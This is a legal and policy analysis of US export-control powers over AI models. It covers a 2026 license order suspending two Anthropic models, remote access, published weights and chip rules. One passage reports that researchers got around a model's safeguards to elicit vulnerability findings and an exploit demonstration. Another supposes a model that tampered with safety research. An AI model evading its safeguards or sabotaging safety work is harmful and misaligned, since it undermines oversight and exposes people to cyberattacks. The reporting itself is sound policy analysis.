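The Commerce Department cited the first two powers in its June letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military intelligence ground to require a license for every foreign person in the world. A letter that stopped a developer from sending weights to a particular data center abroad would be much easier to defend, because the weights would leave the country and the risk would concern a known recipient. A temporary listing would be fairer to the industry than letters, since every developer could read it. None of these steps requires an act of Congress, though a court could decide that BIS had misread its powers.

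### Thieves, Americans and models that stay at home

A spy who copies model weights will not apply for an export license. The theft would be an unlicensed export as well as a crime under other laws, so prosecutors would have one more charge against a thief they could catch, but a foreign intelligence officer in another country would have little to fear. The useful part of the AI Diffusion Rule was its security conditions, because limits on outgoing data and vetting of staff make theft harder even if export law does not deter the thief. But those conditions applied only to copies abroad, so a developer could have kept the original weights on an ordinary server in San Francisco.

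The rule would also have done little about insiders in the United States. The exemption for permanent employees depended on where the employer had its headquarters, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could have worked with the weights without a license. This was reasonable, because requiring a license for each foreign researcher would have disrupted the laboratories, and most of those researchers are no threat. But it left developers to guard against insiders through their own security.

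The rule did not cover misuse by Americans. If a criminal in Ohio used a hosted model to break into a hospital's computers, nothing would have crossed a border. A developer could also have avoided the license requirement by publishing its weights, because publication took them off the control list. If BIS had refused a company permission to send weights to a firm in Warsaw, the company could still lawfully have posted them on the internet. Few developers would give away such a valuable model just to avoid a license, but one that planned to publish anyway would not have needed a license.

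Refusing a license would not have stopped a developer from continuing to train a dangerous model and use it in-house in the United States, even if the model had already tampered with safety research. The exception for allies did not require any test of what a model could do. BIS could have made such tests a condition of an individual license, but only for a developer that had to apply for one.

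## Restricting access to a model that stays on its developer's servers

In June 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, even though the company was not sending the weights anywhere. The requirement lasted 18 days and went further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted hosted access.

The department did this with an is-informed letter. BIS has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip equipment about particular Chinese buyers. The letters are unpublished and take effect at once, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

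### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a small group of organizations doing defensive security work could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the administration. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw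 the model, and that the company refused.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

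Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted at length. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations on a list attached to the letter, to those organizations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

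Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

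### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick relied on one provision of ECRA and one of the EAR. The ECRA provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies. One example it lists is informing a person that a license is required, so an is-informed letter was a suitable way to impose such a control.

Whether a model counts as technology is less clear, because its weights may be the product itself rather than information needed to develop, produce or use one. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which the two models were necessary. The Commerce Department could answer that the weights are information necessary for the use of Fable 5, because nobody can run it without them. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word was there by 1996, long before it could have meant AI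 models of this kind.

The worldwide scope fits this provision fairly well, because the power to impose interim controls is not limited to a list of hostile countries. The AI Diffusion Rule had also required licenses for every destination.

The bigger difficulty is procedural, because the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick to say by 26 June whether his department had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government could argue that interim controls would be useless if they had to wait for public comments. That argument makes practical sense, but it is hard to reconcile with a statute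 that requires the technology to be identified first.

### The military-intelligence rule

The EAR provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), avoids the argument over emerging technology because it applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. Model weights therefore probably qualify. But to use it, BIS has to find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

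The worldwide scope is the problem because the rule Lutnick used concerns military intelligence in a few countries. He applied it to every foreign person, including nurses in Toronto and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the citation odd and notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

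The government's best answer is that items can be diverted. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under a false name and connect through a server in Canada. If Anthropic cannot check nationality, a license requirement for China alone would stop very few such users. This is a decent argument for restricting anonymous consumer accounts, but not for treating a vetted engineer or a well-known foreign bank the same way. Lutnick himself exempted approved partners and Anthropic's staff two weeks later.

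Whether there was an unacceptable risk also depends on facts the government did not publish. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Hoefer mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That fear would fit the military-intelligence rule much better than a weakness Amazon had found. But the report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

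### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If using a hosted model does not count as any of these, neither provision lets the government restrict ordinary customers' access, however dangerous the model is.

Employees with access to the weights are the easiest case for the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the best fit for export law, and showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco could be a deemed export. But he warns that restricting access to the weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

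A customer never sees the model's weights, source code or architecture. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

According to Mayer Brown, the traditional view is that remote use of software is not an export unless the provider transfers technology or source code, and this view rests on three BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Crowell & Moring (2026) noted that cloud companies have relied on it for nearly twenty years. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. BIS can change its interpretation but had not announced a change, so other companies could still rely on the opinions, while Anthropic could not.

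#### The bill to control remote access

Five months before the letter, the House had treated remote access as a gap in the law when it passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January. A committee had approved the bill 51 to 0. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the floor debate that physical export controls do not apply to remote access (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill was still pending in late June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

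Members of Congress were mostly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips, but the House text is broad enough to cover hosted models. The US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to ECRA | Only items on the control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
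| Access | Any network connection from another location | Rented computing infrastructure, from outside the United States |
| Required finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| A Canadian using Fable 5 from Toronto | Covered, if the secretary makes the finding | Not covered |

Under the Senate version, the Commerce Department could not have restricted hosted access to Fable 5, even for a user in Beijing. The bill covers rented machines on which customers run their own software, but Fable 5 is a finished service, and model weights are not on the control list.

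The bill suggests that the government lacked the power, but does not prove it. Representative Gabe Amo said only that existing law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, and Congress sometimes passes a statute to settle a doubt. House members' beliefs in 2026 are also weak evidence of what Congress meant when it enacted ECRA in 2018. BIS restricted remote access to chips in November 2026 without waiting for the bill, though its rule targeted arrangements involving data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

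#### The government's best reply

The government has a stronger argument if it focuses on the model's answers, which go to the customer and may be controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the EAR cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so they may also cover information necessary to develop or use those tools. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for someone in Moscow, the code would cross the border just as it would in an email. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, officials could argue that only cutting off access would.

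In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless adds that the controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good argument for Congress or BIS to write a rule, but it does not show that BIS already had one.

Harvard Law Review raises two objections to the argument from outputs. The first is that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The second is that the dangerous answers did not exist yet, so any access to them was only potential. A letter forbidding Anthropic to give foreign users working attack code would have been much easier to defend, but it would not have restricted most uses of Fable 5.

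The government could also point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. Skilled programmers can sometimes recover source code from object code, the version of a program that computers run, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is not perfect, since distillation may be more practical than reverse engineering. But distillation takes many queries, so limiting their number would address it more directly than banning a Canadian lawyer's single prompt.

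The letter was therefore probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who could access the weights, if the department could justify the risk finding, but probably unlawful as applied to most ordinary customers.

Emergency powers under IEEPA would not clearly have been better. The Treasury already uses them to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA does not allow controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

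### Limits on court review

When a federal agency exceeds its powers, a company usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law requires public notice and comment for most new rules, and lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. Congress exempted functions under ECRA from both provisions (50 U.S.C. 4821), so a company cannot use the Act to argue that BIS gave no reasons, ignored evidence or treated a competitor more favorably.

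A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS acted entirely outside its statutory powers, but the second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington considered whether the Commerce Department could put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over human rights abuses. Because ordinary review was unavailable, the company had to show that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The court found that the company was unlikely to succeed.

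A doubtful reading of "release" might have survived under that standard. The procedural objection to the interim controls was more promising, because ECRA itself sets out the process for identifying emerging technologies, and the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove that process.

A customer's lawsuit could have tested this. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its statutory authority and that the models were informational materials.

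Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The next challenger may also fail to get a ruling, because the government can withdraw a letter before a court decides the case and then send another.

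### Was it a good tool?

Lutnick's letter stopped use of the models around the world within three days of their release by Anthropic, without a vote in Congress, a public comment period or a court order. No other power that officials have used on a frontier model has worked nearly as quickly. That speed could be valuable in a real emergency, such as criminals using a model to shut down hospitals.

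The license requirement was meant for foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 with the same weakness in its safeguards, while a foreign security researcher could not have used it at all. The June 26 exemption was more precise because it named the organizations that could use Mythos 5.

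Officials also kept their reasons private. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The public learned the letter's wording four days later, when Bloomberg published it. The good reasons for withholding a working method of getting around a model's safeguards do not apply to the legal test. Other developers could not tell what would prompt officials to send them a similar letter.

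The lack of a public test also makes it hard to know whether officials treated Anthropic fairly. Anthropic later reported that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including weaker ones of its own, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. Sacks described a much graver danger, the "operability of a cyber weapon", but the government did not publish evidence for it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. None of this proves that officials meant to punish the company, but a rule that applied to every developer would have made that suspicion much easier to answer.

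Hoefer argues that officials must choose between restricting a model only if it gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere and restricting any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. The government might reasonably prefer the second, broader test, because nobody can recall a capability after it has spread. That concern is weaker for a hosted model because the provider can shut it off, although the provider cannot take back an answer that an attacker has already saved.

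The order's direct effect on risk was probably small. If other models could do the same work, losing access to Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers but deprived defenders of a tool they were using. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 security researchers objected to the ban. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, signatories of an open letter did not dispute that the models could write working exploits, but said other models could too.

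The order did lead to one definite improvement, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). Anthropic, which trained it, said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic might have made that change without losing the model for 18 days, though Sacks's account suggests that officials had first asked for a fix and not received one.

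The order may matter more for future models. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before release, and to assign staff and computing power to joint testing. Some of this built on existing cooperation. But export law does not require developers to submit models for testing, and Lutnick used the threat of renewed controls to secure Anthropic's cooperation on unreleased models.

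Restricting access also caused diplomatic problems. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. A foreign company that depends on an American model has to consider that it might suddenly lose access through no fault of its own.

Anthropic said that government officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

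### What a published control would change

BIS could move partway toward such a process without a new statute by listing dangerous models in its temporary category, 0Y521. It used this category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images. The entry described the software's functions, so any company could check its own product against it. The entry required a license for exports to every destination except Canada.

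An equivalent entry for frontier models would apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. BIS would have to specify which abilities or technical features made a model too sensitive to export, and it could exclude those already available in open-weight models, as the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do. Developers would have time to build nationality checks or apply for licenses before a launch. The entry would lapse after a year unless BIS renewed it, whereas Lutnick's June 12 letter applied "until further notice". If BIS kept the usual exception for Canada, Canadian employees of a company like Legion could keep working.

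Writing the description would be hard. A compute threshold would miss efficient models, and a threshold based on hacking tests might require BIS to publish what the NSA wants to keep classified. An entry would also take longer to prepare than a letter, so BIS might still want letters for emergencies. It could limit each letter to a few weeks and publish the legal reasons once the immediate danger had passed.

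A 0Y521 entry would specify which models were controlled but leave open whether answering a customer's prompt is an export. A developer could therefore still argue that it needed a license to send the weights to Toronto but not to let someone in Toronto use the model.

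## Published weights and research outside export controls

A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download needs no export license, even if people in China download them, because the EAR do not apply to published technology and software. BIS wrote that exclusion and has already narrowed it for encryption software and for files used to make guns, so it could try to do the same for weights. But requiring a developer to get permission before publishing weights raises free-speech problems that requiring a license to send a file to one customer mostly avoids.

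### What counts as published

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations, defines unclassified technology or software as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, as is handing it out at an open conference or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it.

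Whether downloadable weights meet the test depends on the terms of the download. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 under the MIT license in June 2026, according to the legal and security site Lawfare. That license lets anyone copy and share the files, so weights released under it clearly meet the test. Weights fail the test if users must promise not to share them. Many open-weight licenses fall between these cases, allowing people to share a model but forbidding certain uses, such as weapons work. Weights under these licenses probably pass, because the test concerns sharing rather than use, but a license that forbade sharing with particular companies would be a harder case.

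Some private sharing counts as publication too. A researcher may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or people doing fundamental research, as long as the researcher intends to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it.

### Fundamental research

A second exclusion, section 734.8 in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers unpublished technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. If a model qualifies, a university can let a foreign student work on it without triggering the rules on deemed exports.

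Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Companies can qualify as well as universities, but not for training a model whose weights they intend to keep closed. A company training a model that it planned to give away would have a fair claim, though BIS might answer that building a product is not fundamental research.

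Research loses its protection from export controls when a university or company decides to restrict the results or keep them proprietary. It also loses the protection if the researchers let a sponsor veto publication, and regains it when the restriction ends. Research stays protected if the researchers accept a short delay to protect a patent, or let the sponsor check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets.

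The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a frontier developer lends a university its closed weights for a safety study, the findings may be fundamental research, but the weights are still subject to the EAR.

Work that researchers voluntarily submit to the government before publication still counts as fundamental research, and so stays outside export controls, if they release it in line with the review. This could matter if the White House extended its 2026 testing framework to open-weight models. A developer that ignored the reviewers' conditions might lose that status for its unreleased weights, although it could still publish them under section 734.7.

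### Technology, software or neither

Both exclusions cover technology and software, but weights are not clearly either. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights are an array of numbers that a separate program loads and uses in its calculations. BIS classified them as technology in ECCN 4E091, but that entry no longer exists.

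The deemed export rule applies to unpublished weights if they are technology. If they are software, it probably doesn't, because the only software it covers is source code, which people can read, and weights look more like object code. Publishing the weights takes them outside the EAR in either case.

The third possibility is worse for the government. Under a note in BIS's rules, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. BIS then could not control the export of even the most secret weights unless it could classify them as a commodity, the EAR's term for articles and materials. That term fits a computer file poorly. Using it would also have a large side effect, because the exclusion for published information in section 734.7 does not mention commodities and so would not cover published weights. BIS therefore has good reason to keep treating weights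 as technology, even though it loses control of them once they are published.

### The same weights in four months

Suppose a company in Boston trains a model to sell, then decides to give it away. Assume that BIS treats the weights as technology and has not sent the company a letter.

| Month | What the company does | Are the weights subject to the EAR? | Does it need a license? |
|---|---|---|---|
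| March | Keeps the weights on its own servers | Yes, probably as EAR99 | Generally no |
| April | Sends them to a bank in Japan under a confidentiality agreement | Yes, because one chosen partner is not the public | Not for an ordinary bank, but yes for a company on the Entity List whose listing covers all items |
| June | Posts them for unrestricted download | No | No, for any destination |
| July | Fine-tunes a private version for the bank | The new version is; the posted one is not | Same answer as in April |

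In June, a company on the Entity List can download the file that the Boston company could not have sent it in April. Taking the file down in August would not restore control, because the Boston company has already made the weights public and anyone with a copy can repost it.

### Could BIS license the act of posting?

Suppose BIS learns in May that the model gives useful help with a pathogen. It could send an is-informed letter requiring a license for every export of the weights. The company might still post them. Uploading the file to a server in Virginia is not an export, and on this reading the weights would already be published, and so no longer controlled, before the first foreigner downloaded them.

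BIS might reply that the upload and the foreign downloads are one act, and that a company should not avoid a license requirement by sending the file to everyone at once. That makes sense as policy, but the current wording favors the company.

BIS could change the wording. Section 734.1(c) makes clear that the part of the EAR containing the exclusions describes how far BIS has used its legal authority, not the limit of that authority. One precedent is encryption software, some of which stays under the EAR after publication. The definition of an export for such software includes putting it online where foreigners can get it. Another precedent dates from 2020, since when certain gun files have stayed under the EAR if they are posted online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool that makes a firearm or its frame.

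The gun exception is the better precedent for AI because it depends on what a file does when someone loads it into a machine. An equivalent could cover weights that are ready to run and that exceed a set level of ability in tests of hacking or biology.

Other laws can apply to publication even where the EAR do not. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included an official answer to a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not have involved the EAR, but could have brought penalties under other laws. Secrecy orders and injunctions against publication are further, separate powers.

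### The encryption cases

The US government has tried before to require licenses for publishing code. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, so people needed the State Department's permission to put it online. President Clinton moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department in 1996. Three men challenged the controls in court.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. The judges held that cryptographers express ideas in source code and that the export licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court to check their refusals.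 The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the rehearing never happened, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003. People still cite the panel's opinion for the idea that code is speech, although it is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts should consider what the code can do. They returned the case to the lower court because the rules had changed, so they never decided whether the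 license requirement was lawful. Their holding on source code still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk of code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but classified the disk as a munition. In *Karn v. US Department of State* (1996), a district judge in Washington upheld both decisions. The judge assumed that the disk contained speech, but found that the government was controlling it for its function and not its ideas. The appeals court sent the case back the next year, after the controls had moved to the Commerce Department. It did not rule on the speech question, which left only the district judge's opinion, and that does not bind other judges.

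A later case unrelated to exports, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), may be a better guide to how courts would treat posting weights. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. The decision binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

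Most published encryption source code is now outside the EAR. Since 2021, developers have had to notify BIS and the NSA only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The corresponding object code is also outside the EAR if it is public too. The rules still contain the distinction that Karn complained about. A printed book of encryption code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk is subject to them unless it meets the conditions for public release.

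### Are weights speech?

None of these courts considered model weights, which people cannot read. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. A second article in Lawfare argues that weights generally express nothing, so a limit on transferring them would target dangerous capabilities, not expression. If that is right, the government needs little more than a rational reason for its rule.

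At the other extreme, Lawfare has also published the argument that language models are pure speech. Under this view, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Barthold (2026) offers some support for this view in *AI + 1A*, arguing that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information and developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails.

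Barthold's argument is about a model's answers rather than the weights that produce them, but it may still apply to weights, since nobody can get the answers without them. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, though ink expresses nothing by itself. The comparison is weaker for a model trained on genetic sequences, whose output is hard to describe as expression.

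Courts will probably treat weights as partly expressive and partly functional, as they did with code in *Junger* and *Corley*. The argument that weights are expressive is that researchers study and compare them to learn how models work. Courts would then usually apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and cannot restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule for models that have shown in testing that they can help make pathogens might well survive. A ban on posting any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be much harder to defend, because it would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

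A license requirement has an extra problem because judges are most suspicious of rules that restrict speech in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case on film censorship. The censor had to act quickly, and could keep a film off the screen only by going to court and proving its case. The court then had to rule promptly.

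A license to post weights under ECRA would offer little of this. Congress exempted BIS's decisions from ordinary court review, and lack of review was one of the faults the *Bernstein* panel found in the 1990s. BIS could set itself deadlines, but a full hearing before a judge would probably require a new statute. Vagle's approach would slow officials down in an emergency, but it would make a licensing system much more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

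### A release that nobody can recall

Even a lawful restriction could do more harm than good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) credits open-weight models with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools. It also warns that current rules are not equipped for the risks of a release that developers cannot recall. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that limiting how fast a model runs, one of the simplest ways to slow an attacker who uses a hosted model, is impossible when the model runs on someone else's hardware.

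The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised the Biden administration in 2024 on whether to restrict published model weights. It thought that restricting models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to develop, and that restricting advanced models generally might keep rival countries from building on them. But restrictions would also reduce transparency. The agency recommended gathering evidence and imposing no restrictions for now.

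The 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control* calls irreversibility the strongest argument for blocking an open release. It would still allow a block only on extraordinary evidence, and only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That standard is sensible for a permanent ban but too strict for a short delay, which burdens a developer much less.

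The danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. Drawing on work by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mishcon de Reya concludes that the important question is how close a model is to the frontier on dangerous capabilities, not simply whether its weights are open. Releasing a model weaker than last year's open ones adds very little danger. The first open model that could reliably break into hospital computer systems would add much more, and delaying its release by a few months would give defenders time to repair their software. The same delay would help less against a biological threat, because vaccines take longer to develop than software patches.

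A delay also achieves little if someone else publishes a similar model first. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, advertising access without borders. The next day, according to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 27 July another Chinese developer posted the weights of Kimi K3. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, places that model within one generation of the American frontier.

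BIS has no practical way to stop a company in Beijing from posting model weights there. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered some weights made abroad, excluded published ones. The Chinese government could do more to stop such releases, and in July it was apparently considering its own export restrictions, including on open-weight models (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

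R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Restriction mostly just determines who has easy access if equally capable open models exist, but it still delays the capability's spread when the restricted model is well ahead of every open one.

An article in Just Security objects that checking the nationality of people who download a model would destroy open access without doing much about misuse at home. Such checks would also do little about misuse abroad, since one American with a copy could post it again. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a more modest proposal that the government should not ban open models but should not exempt them from duties to reduce risk. Testing before release would fit that proposal and would not depend on export law.

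### Where export controls can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The EAR suggest some candidates.

Export controls can still apply before a model's weights are published, when BIS can restrict private transfers to foreign partners. They can also apply to a model's answers, which are not public just because its weights are. If an American company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and sent a foreign customer controlled missile designs, it could be exporting technology. Just Security points out that the EAR's definition of technology does not depend on whether a person or an AI produced the information. Tests by the Law Reform Institute, with help from an expert on arms export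 rules, suggested that this is a practical concern. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favors focusing on the companies that provide access to models, though it argues for abandoning export controls that do not work. Controls on private transfers and on companies' answers to foreign customers do not affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

Section 744.6 of the EAR also limits the support Americans can give to foreign weapons programs and military intelligence, even when they send nothing that is controlled. An American engineer who helped a foreign military intelligence agency adapt a downloaded model could therefore need a license, even though the published weights are not subject to the EAR.

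The Entity List is of limited use here. In July, Uren thought the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to it. A listing could make chips harder for a company to buy, but it would not stop the company from publishing its next model or downloading an American one.

Running a model still takes chips after its weights are published. A trillion-parameter model has 2 terabytes of weights, which fill the memory of 25 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size reduces that to seven chips. A small criminal group could rent seven, so the need for chips is a weak barrier to a single attack, but a company or army would need far more to serve the model to millions of people.

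Training needs even more computing power, so American chip controls can affect a foreign open model before its weights exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips applies whether those companies plan to sell their models or give them away.

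## Limiting the computing power foreign developers can use

A Chinese developer can train a model without American permission, but it needs thousands of advanced chips to do so. American companies such as Nvidia design nearly all of the best ones, and the foreign direct product rule can give BIS jurisdiction over them even if they ship directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. BIS can therefore act before a model exists for a use-based rule to cover.

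BIS cannot use export controls to limit the computing power of a developer that buys its chips and trains its model in the United States, because that developer exports nothing, however dangerous its model turns out to be. Even a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside the newest restrictions, which concern overseas data centers.

### Buying needed a license, renting did not

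Since November 2023, companies based in China or another Group D:5 country have needed a license to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*. But these companies could still rent the same chips, because BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 left rented computing capacity outside the EAR, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains.

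The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July drew attention to this gap. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap on 19 November with the interim final rule that also removed the AI Diffusion Rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing BIS's announcement, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the interim rule, which is unusual. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS said the purpose was to undermine those companies' ability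 to train advanced models on American chips.

The rule requires a license for the chips but does not classify renting out computing power as an export. The requirement covers an American chip even inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

### About 758 chips

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

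989 × 16 ≈ 15,824 TPP

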